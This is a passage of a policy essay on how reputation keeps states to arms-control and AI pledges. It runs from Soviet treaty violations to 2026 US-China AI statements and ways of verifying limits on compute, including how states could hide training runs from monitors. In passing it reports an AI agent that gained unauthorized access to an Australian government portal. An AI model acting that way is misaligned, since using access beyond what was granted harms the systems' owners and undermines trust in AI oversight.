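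In 1998 a Russian general who helped to run the defence ministry's biological directorate contradicted the admission, again denying that the compound had caused the deaths, Wampler and Blanton report. American officials have not trusted Russia on the subject since. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes a later State Department finding that Russia was failing to meet its commitments on biological weapons. The State Department's compliance report (2025) still had a section on Russia under the convention.

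### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies a commercial advantage. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for such theft the year before and was threatening sanctions. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage.

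This makes a breach very hard to prove. A hacker who copies the design of a jet engine may be working for an air force, which the pledge allows, or for a manufacturer, which it forbids. The victim sees the same intrusion in both cases, so investigators have to find out who received the design and why.

The evidence of compliance was mixed from the start. Within weeks the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government were still attacking technology and pharmaceutical firms. In 2016 another company, FireEye, reported that intrusions by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen steeply, but the fall began in mid-2014, before the pledge. It may have happened because China was reorganizing its hacking operations or avoiding the easily detected ones. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China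 had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, but that attacks had dropped sharply after 2015.

The United States indicted two more alleged hackers the following month, and it cited cyber theft among its reasons for the tariffs it imposed on Chinese goods in 2018. China has never admitted a breach. An observer could reasonably conclude either that the pledge reduced the theft for a year or two or that it made no difference, so the case is a poor test of whether exposure damages credibility.

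| Pledge | Time until others found out | Time until the state admitted it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | None, as Moscow announced the tests | None | American tests resumed, with no more uninspected moratoria |
| ABM Treaty radar | About 4 years after construction began | 6 more years | Washington made new strategic treaties conditional on a remedy |
| Biological weapons ban | About 5 years to suspicion and 14 to firm evidence, from 1975 | 12 years after suspicion, 2 after firm evidence | Public accusations, private protests and lasting distrust on this subject |
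| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Weeks, on disputed evidence | Never | Indictments, and part of the case for tariffs |

How long a breach took to discover depended mostly on what it looked like from outside. A ten-storey radar takes years to build and shows up in satellite photographs, while a germ laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. The prospect of a lost reputation deters little when discovery takes as long as it did for the biological programme. The leaders who admitted to the radar and the germ programme had not made the original decisions, so the people who chose to cheat bore little of the reputational loss.

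### An honest renunciation that Moscow doubted

The Soviet programme grew even though its main rival had given up biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce them and destroy its stocks. He extended the order to toxins a few months later, and the Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

Many Soviet specialists did not believe him. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has described an operation from that period in which double agents fed Moscow false information about secret American weapons work. If the operation influenced Soviet officials, the United States made its own true statement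 less credible by telling a separate lie.

In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had broken the pledge by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in violation of Nixon's order. The amount was militarily trivial, but it had stayed hidden for five years.

It is hard to know how much the disbelief mattered. Alibek was writing long afterwards and had reason to present his work as a response to an American threat. Soviet generals may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, particularly if they expected to be the only ones with them. But the American pledge, though almost entirely honest, did not reassure the Soviets, as a restraint pledge is supposed to do. The United States offered no inspections that would have shown Soviet officials the laboratories had closed.

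### When the accuser is wrong

States that accuse others of breaking pledges also risk their own reputation for honesty. In February 2003 Powell, by then secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was hiding them from inspectors. The United States invaded the next month. In the autumn of 2004 its own investigators reported that Iraq had no stockpiles. Most of the officials involved seem to have believed the claims, but people who had heard them stated as certain could not easily tell an honest mistake from a lie.

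The effect showed ten years later, when the American and British governments made an accusation that was true. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and both governments blamed the Syrian army. The House of Commons rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. During the debate Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that the Iraq episode had "poisoned" public opinion. Members had other reasons to vote no, including weariness of war and doubts about what air strikes would achieve.

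In the winter of 2021–22 the United States warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. At a State Department briefing three weeks before the invasion, a reporter asking for evidence brought up the Iraqi weapons. The French and German governments doubted that a full invasion was coming. But Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of the defence staff, later said his services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. This is the kind of judgement about power and interests that Press describes, and it does not depend on the American record. Britain agreed with the American warning, though it had been equally wrong about Iraq.

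American officials seem to have learned from their mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, they released unusual amounts of detail about Russian troop positions, some of which outsiders could check against commercial satellite pictures. The invasion on 24 February 2022 proved them right within weeks. Such warnings repair an accuser's credibility much faster than claims about hidden weapons, because everyone soon sees whether they were true.

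### Does the damage spread to other pledges?

In Sartori's model, an exposed liar loses credibility on every subject. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that governments judge each other more selectively. A state keeps an agreement as long as the benefits outweigh the burden of complying, and both vary over time. When a state breaks an agreement, others should trust it less only on agreements that it values no more than the broken one and whose burdens rise and fall for similar reasons.

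They give the example of a teenager who is hired to build a website but turns out not to know how. A new neighbour might decide he is untrustworthy and cancel a plan to let him look after the house, but someone who has known him for years would conclude only that he overrates his programming and would still trust him with the house. Similarly, they argue, Germany did not need reassurance about American protection when a small Haitian force turned away American troops, because it knew the United States valued the two commitments very differently. A small ally that thinks it matters as little as the abandoned one has more reason to worry.

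The legal scholar Andrew Guzman gives reputation a larger role. In Rachel Brewster's summary of his book *How International Law Works*, states offer their reputation as collateral when they make agreements, and only states with good reputations get the benefits of cooperation. Blandford notes that Guzman makes an exception for arms agreements.

Blandford argues that a state that breaks a security commitment looks dangerous as well as unreliable, and that others respond by forming alliances against it, arming themselves and withdrawing informal cooperation. A clear violation makes this easier because it gives many governments the same signal at once. He cites early Soviet violations of wartime agreements, which he thinks helped to unite the Western alliance.

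The arms cases mostly support Downs and Jones. In its 1985 compliance report, the United States accused the Soviet Union of nine violations, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, yet two years later it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the Soviets. On 1 June 1990, two weeks after the ambassadors' protest about germ weapons, Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to destroy chemical weapons. Bush raised the germ programme with Gorbachev privately the next day.

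These treaties are weak evidence, though, because they included inspections, so the Americans did not have to rely on Soviet promises. The promises exchanged in the autumn of 1991 are a better test because neither side provided for inspections. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied with similar promises. The American government knew that Soviet officials had been lying about biological weapons, but it still treated the Soviet promises as worth having. It may have done so because it wanted to withdraw the American weapons anyway and feared that the Soviet Union was losing control of its own.

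The United States refused to conclude new strategic treaties until Moscow dealt with the radar. Downs and Jones distinguish a reputational penalty from a linkage penalty, in which a state withholds something valuable to force the violator to change its behaviour. The American refusal was a linkage penalty, rather than evidence that distrust had spread from one treaty to others. If American officials had simply stopped believing Soviet promises, dismantling one building would not have restored their trust so quickly.

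The radar case also suggests that a cover story can damage trust beyond the treaty that was broken. If Washington had known that the Soviet military put the radar in the wrong place to avoid building in the Arctic, it would have learned little about whether Moscow would keep other treaties, where this problem did not arise. Because Moscow claimed that the station was for tracking objects in space, American hardliners were free to assume that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war.

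The size of R depends on which view is right. Suppose that only a share s of a state's future dealings resemble the pledge it broke, and that others distrust it only in those. The condition for keeping a pledge becomes

g ≤ d × s × R.

With R = 0.11 and s = 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 0.0275. A breach that gains 0.03 per period is then worthwhile even if discovery is certain, whereas with R at its full value a 27 percent chance of discovery was enough to deter it. Blandford's strategic costs would add to the right-hand side, but there is little sign of them in these cases. The Soviet Union already faced a hostile alliance and a large American arms programme when its violations came to light. Exposure might have done far more harm to a state with more friends to lose.

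Downs and Jones accept that damage to a state's reputation can spread beyond one treaty. They consider security agreements more "central" than environmental ones, since a shock that makes a state abandon an ally is likely to affect its trade as well. They also admit that governments may be unable to make the fine distinctions their theory requires. Distrust of Russia over biological weapons has outlasted the Soviet state, which goes against Brewster's argument, as Blandford reports it, that a new government can repair a damaged reputation. One explanation is that the same military institutions kept running the laboratories and denying what had happened there.

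False accusations seem to have caused wider doubt than broken pledges. The yellow rain affair made people doubt a true claim about anthrax, and people brought up the claims about Iraq again over sarin in Syria and troops near Ukraine. Downs and Jones's rule can explain this, because a government breaks different pledges for different reasons, but its accusations usually come from the same intelligence agencies and rely on evidence it will not publish. Someone who learns that those agencies were wrong once has a reason to doubt their later reports.

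## What states have said about AI restraint

Governments have promised far less about AI than they once promised about nuclear tests or germ weapons. The main declarations, most of them by the United States and China, concern how armed forces use AI or commit officials to talk about it. None commits a major power to stop developing more capable systems. In judging each declaration, it helps to ask whether any conduct would clearly break it, whether other governments could see that conduct, and whether the state gave up anything it wanted. Other governments learn little when a state keeps a promise not to do something it never meant to do.

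Vague wording weakens a pledge much as poor monitoring does. A state keeps its pledge when g ≤ d × R, and vague wording lowers d, the chance that others become convinced of a breach, because observers may know exactly what happened and still disagree about whether it broke the promise. Suppose monitors have a 50 percent chance of discovering the conduct, and observers who know about it have a 90 percent chance of agreeing that it was a breach. Then d is 0.45, and with R = 0.11 the pledge holds if the temptation g is at most about 0.05 per period. If the chance of agreement is only 20 percent, d falls to 0.10 and the limit to 0.011. Clear wording, with a 90 percent chance of agreement, would give about the same limit if the detection rate were 11 percent.

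### The declarations of 2023 and 2024

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. The declaration is not legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states accept that they should review military AI for legality, test it, keep it under a responsible human chain of command and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Qualifiers such as "appropriate" weaken many of these duties. An army that tested a targeting system for one afternoon could call that appropriate, and outsiders would not see the tests. The United States gave up little by making the declaration, because the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons already required much of the same.

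In a sharper sentence in the February version, the State Department asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had made that promise together in 2022. The State Department left the sentence out of the November text.

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed nuclear weapons and AI in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House account, reported in the Vietnamese newspaper article *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* (Báo Gia Lai), they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The Chinese government's summary repeated the point, so both governments put this promise in writing.

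The 2024 promise covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention the steps that inform it. Software might sort the radar data, classify it as an attack and show the president a single recommended response with four minutes to choose. A human would still make the decision, so the government could say it had kept the 2024 promise, although it would arguably have broken the one from 2022. A fully automatic launch system would break both, but it would be part of a command network that no rival is allowed to inspect.

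Neither government seems to have wanted such a system, though the Soviet Union built something close to one in the 1980s. Called Perimeter, it could pass launch orders to Soviet missiles if the country's leaders were dead, but it reportedly kept a few officers in the chain. The United States made no new concession in 2024, but Xi's agreement was new. A State Department official had publicly asked China for it six months earlier.

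### One summit, two texts

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington in September had a more definite outcome, which each government published in its own words. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets its AI passage beside the American one. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

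| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are slight, except for the name. The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, but it kept writing "AI" and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. The name itself was unimportant, but within a day the White House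 had claimed an agreement that the Chinese text did not support. Two months later, an American official was the only source for a much more important agreement.

The two governments had used the same words for different things before. At the May summit, they had agreed to seek "strategic stability". In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compares their accounts of the summit and describes the result as a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine.

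Neither of the September texts restrains the development or use of AI. A government could break its promise by refusing to attend the November exchange, and everyone would notice. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, later said that the presidents' own meeting in November would advance the dialogue, so a government could argue that this meeting counted as the exchange.

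It would be much harder to show that a government had failed to report an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other. A government that kept quiet about an accident could say that it was too minor to report. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement but argue that the two countries need to make a habit of talking.

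A habit of giving notice of incidents could matter for honesty, because each notice may later prove true or false. Notices of small accidents would build the kind of record that earns trust in Fudenberg and colleagues' model. But Sobel's argument implies that a government that would lie about a grave accident also has good reason to be truthful about small ones.

### Bessent's November speech

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and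 competition* (2026).

Bessent offered no slowdown. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) described the dialogue as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development", and the headline of The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* said he "won't slow" the American effort. Both phrases are the outlets' own. The passages of the speech quoted by The Straits Times contain neither a promise to slow down nor a vow not to. If he left the subject out, he said nothing about it that could prove false. He could have broken a vow never to slow down, but China probably would not have complained.

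The rest of the speech contains almost no promise that could be broken, because Bessent said what he expected to happen and each government can choose which of its testing practices to call its best. Sharing those practices might still involve a small sacrifice, since a method for testing a dangerous capability can show a rival how advanced that capability is. This is a mild version of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe with weapons inspectors.

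Bessent also said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). They had met in May and September and planned two more meetings before the end of the year. If Bessent is right, any trust built at these meetings may be tied to the two leaders personally, as in Guisinger and Smith's model. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a pledge about AI would need to last longer than that.

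### An understanding known from one side

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives the agreement in three forms:

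- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different promises. If humans must be involved in every military decision that AI makes, an AI system on a warship could not shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's approval. If the promise covers only the launch of a major operation, almost every government already keeps it, because wars begin with orders from people. Under that promise, a general could approve an offensive and let software choose each target for the next month. The scope of the middle version depends on what counts as a major action and how much supervision a system needs before it is no longer autonomous.

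The American government has not said whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" that week. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the statement's subjects as United Nations reform, nuclear risk, energy supplies and international courts.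 Because Russia was a party to that text, an understanding between Trump and Xi would more naturally appear in the Chinese account of their own meeting. In that account, according to Rediff (2026), China's news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz found no limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account either.

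Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September. Bessent may therefore have turned a general remark into a specific commitment, much as the White House had done with "super intelligence". Xi may instead have agreed to more in private than his officials wanted to publish, and the public record fits both explanations.

In practice, Bessent's account binds the United States more than China, because breaking it could do more harm to the American reputation. If an American commander let software launch an attack, critics could quote Bessent, whereas if a Chinese commander did so, Beijing could reply that it had promised only human control in general. The account binds even the United States only loosely, because a Treasury secretary does not command the armed forces. The White House did not answer a request for comment on the agreement, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026),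 an article in The Epoch Times. Trump did say that day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

How much the two governments gave up depends on which version of the agreement they meant. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Requiring human approval of every decision would sacrifice some of that speed. The United States would also lose something, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans to expand the military's use of AI and drones through an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September. Under the narrowest version, neither army would have to change its plans. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which suggests that the American government did not think it had conceded anything in the race.

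Liao warned that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. An army could then break the spirit of the promise without anyone deciding to, and its government might sincerely report that humans were still involved.

The United States could make its side of the promise more credible by passing a law, a form of tying hands. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment in military uses of AI. Frudd reports that Congress has not passed them.

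| Declaration | What would clearly break it | Could others see that? | What the state gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Hardly anything | Rarely | Little beyond existing policy |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | A launch system with no human in it | Not from outside | Little |
| Summit texts, September 2026 | Refusing to attend the November exchange | Yes | Nothing in AI itself |
| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | Nothing | Does not apply | Perhaps some secrecy about testing |
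| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Software starting a major operation alone | Only with difficulty | Nothing, or some speed in war, depending on the version |

The two countries' armed forces have worked in more detail on older dangers. According to The Korea Times, officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The Chinese list from September included an agreement to conclude a military memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the newspaper reported on 3 December that progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Since the agreement set no date, the delay doesn't show that either government has broken its word.

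### Two readings of an open refusal

On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He meant the rules, although his words literally describe a freeze. NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is* notes that he has repeatedly opposed measures he thinks would slow AI. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

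China's refusal is less direct. The statement that China wants to leave things as they are comes from Trump, while Xi spoke in public about managing AI and keeping it under human control. Earlier in September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for developers and governments to slow the most advanced AI work. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media called his warnings "fearmongering".

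Both governments may be protecting their reputations for honesty. A government that does not intend to slow AI development keeps its credibility by declining to say that it will, like a state in Sartori's model that admits it will not fight. If so, the narrow promises that Washington and Beijing do make deserve more trust, because the two governments have shown that they will refuse to make promises they do not mean.

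The opposite reading is that neither government cares whether others believe it on this subject. Refusing to slow down pleases companies and investors, and it loses nothing abroad if no foreign government would have believed a promise to slow down. Even a state that puts no value on its word would refuse in that case, because a false promise would gain it nothing.

A government's refusal to promise AI restraint is stronger evidence that it guards its word when a false promise would have been tempting. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to guard its word or be indifferent to it, and that a government that guards its word would refuse 95 percent of the time. If a lie could have persuaded a rival to slow down, an indifferent government might refuse only 30 percent of the time, and a refusal would raise the observer's confidence that the government guards its word from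 50 to 76 percent. If a lie would have achieved little, an indifferent government might refuse 80 percent of the time, and a refusal would raise that confidence only to 54 percent.

The second set of invented numbers looks closer to the facts. China probably would not have slowed down in response to an American promise it couldn't check, and much of Trump's coalition would have disliked a promise to slow down. Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

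American officials may also find it hard to say when they would slow down. Amodei argues that democracies can slow only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. She thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because Americans still fear losing the race even though evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind. If she is right, a promise to slow down once the country is safely ahead would fail the specificity test, since no lead would oblige anyone to act. A promise that specified how to measure the lead and how large it must be would be easier to break and so more informative.

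AI companies offer a comparison because some have made more specific promises than any government. In February 2026 Anthropic openly rewrote its safety policy and dropped a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This disappointed people who had relied on the commitment but did not deceive them, a difference that mattered to the participants in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment. A company can more easily drop a promise quietly when outsiders cannot see whether it is being kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on commitments that the industry had made from 2023, using only public evidence. The average score was 52 percent overall but 17 percent on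 securing the files that contain a trained model, where eleven companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published no evidence.

### How much each government wants to be believed

The American and Chinese governments have shown most interest in being believed about accidents. ChinaTechNews reports that in June an agent built by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If an American system did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington would urgently need to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, and Beijing would have the same need if the roles were reversed. The incident channel is useful only if each side believes what the other sends through it.

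Honesty about AI could be valuable to a state if it makes others believe that state during an incident. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in each period of an incident in which being believed saves a state 1, the value of the most valuable land in Sartori's game. A state that others ignored for two periods would lose 0.05 × 1.71, or about 0.09, on top of the 0.11 that it loses in ordinary disputes. The numbers are invented, but they show how a state that does not intend to restrain its AI could still have a reason to be careful about what it promises. That reason is weaker if the other side treats a false pledge and a false accident report as unrelated, as Downs and Jones would predict.

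American officials have not been careful in their statements. Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding in one interview, and no written statement released after the talks makes clear which one the presidents meant. Trump's position also shifted. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails. In November VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Frudd quotes him saying that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules. A foreign ministry tracking these statements would struggle to tell which ones the United States meant to honour. This counts somewhat against the flattering interpretation of the American refusal to slow down.

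Some American officials do try to be believed on wider questions. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime, and that he thought the Chinese understood this. He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Admitting an aim that Beijing dislikes made his assurance more plausible than friendly words alone would have. But he was discussing military strategy, and The Korea Times does not report any similar assurance about AI.

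China's texts are more careful. Its officials declined to use the term "super intelligence" even as a courtesy, and published only a general statement about human control. A government that cares about keeping its word would write this way, but so would one that wants to avoid obligations. China's statements on AI are consistent partly because they contain little that later statements could contradict.

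### Accusations of bad faith

The United States and China have each accused the other of using AI safety as a competitive tactic. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China catch up, while Chinese critics thought Amodei's warnings were meant to keep the United States ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

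The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and extended the limits to chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury, Bessent's department, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. The United States had not promised to leave its chip controls unchanged, so it broke no pledge, but the commentators who had doubted its motives could say they had been right.

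The two governments have continued to make agreements despite the accusations. In November 2025, days after a trade truce between Trump and Xi, Bessent called China an "unreliable partner", according to TaiwanPlus' *US Treasury Secretary Calls China Unreliable Partner, Warns of More Tariffs*. A year later he presented an understanding with Xi as a major achievement. He may have come to trust China more, but the chip rule makes it more likely that the understanding risked too little to require trust.

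Bessent also said in the CNBC interview announcing the understanding that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. This claim is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agent's break-in to the Australian portal five months earlier. Chinese officials who heard the interview had reason to doubt his accuracy on AI incidents, the subject the new channel depends on.

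## Would a broken AI pledge be found, and how soon

If the United States and China replaced their vague statements about AI with precise pledges, how well a wish to be believed kept them honest would depend on how likely others were to discover a breach, and how soon. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some numbers on detection for a limit on large training runs, which no major power has promised. They give hardly any for a rule that humans must decide on military force, or for a promise that nobody will use a dangerous system even inside the organisation that built it.

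### A limit on large training runs

Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, so a limit would probably cap the number of calculations in a single run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a cap of between 10^24 and 10^27 calculations. A lower cap could be broken with a smaller data centre. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip researchers use as a standard unit, would pass 10^24 calculations in about three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^27 in eight years.

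Cheating is hardest in a data centre that the state has opened to monitoring. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that, within a day, a power meter outside the chips exposed most training runs disguised as inference, the work of running a finished model to answer requests. The best disguise still escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. A meter also reveals much less than an inspector would see, which eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between monitoring and secrecy. But the result covers only the disguises tested, and the state has to let the meter in. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, expects in his working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust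 AI compute verification*, that simple totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, will not be enough for verification between rivals.

A state could instead hide the data centre. Satellites can find a large one without the state's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one automated classifier recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four of the smaller ones. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, while small ones look like ordinary buildings. Electricity records are less useful because some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study that used public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to see smaller sites. But the threshold applies only to sites that nobody tried to hide.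 Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as one layer of verification that must be combined with others.

Chip records are another way to detect a broken pledge. The research organisation Epoch AI finds data centres through news, satellite images and its earlier research, then checks permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had looked only for big sites and had located those housing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but had traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.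 Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, but the total puts a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

Chip smuggling is rare evidence of how much diversion comes to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations have documented nearly 300,000, which is about 45 percent of Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 and about 19 percent of the top of the range. These controls are American rules, not a pledge that China made, but a state building a hidden cluster would have to get its chips past similar checks.

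Governments that cooperated on monitoring could probably do better. Plan A, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the United States and China jointly track all AI chips. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent confidence interval and assumes that both governments act competently. Of the 20.2 million chips above, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000, far below Koopmanschap and Barten's million. The estimates differ mostly because Koopmanschap and Barten relied on public data, while Plan A gives both governments the chipmakers' customer records and a right to send auditors. The group says its members had different intuitions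 about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

Inspections can settle suspicions raised by images and records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining inspections of suspect sites with aerial images, public sources and documents from companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment. It warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which would weaken methods that look for one big building. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) takes up this problem because the institute's draft agreement had not dealt with it well enough. That draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would require states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16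 H100s.

Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews may reveal violations that instruments miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers these methods usable within a year but does not say how often they would succeed. Small sites also employ fewer people who could reveal a violation.

Releasing a model would reveal its abilities, but a state that broke a training limit could keep the model to itself. Even if the state released it, outsiders could learn little from the model about how it was trained. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If a Chinese model suddenly improved, the cause might be a training run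 that broke the limit, distillation or a cleverer method.

A training limit is the easiest AI pledge to check. An article in War on the Rocks compares verifiable AI limits with the test-ban talks and describes monitoring the computing used for training as the most straightforward option, because data centres and their power supplies are visible.

### A rule that humans decide on military force

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI in weapons face severe political challenges. The rule that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is one of the difficult ones. A satellite can photograph a missile battery but not the software that tells it when to fire, and that software may need too few chips for anyone to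 notice. An inspector would have to watch the command network in operation, which no army will show its rival.

A broken pledge could still be discovered through insiders, intelligence services or the conduct of war. An officer might reveal that commanders approve hundreds of targets without looking at them, or a spy might obtain a manual. In battle, a defence that responded faster than any human could would be recognisably automated. But if a person pressed a button after a machine had chosen the target, outsiders would see the same strike whether the person had considered it for ten minutes or two seconds. An enemy might also blame software for an ordinary human mistake.

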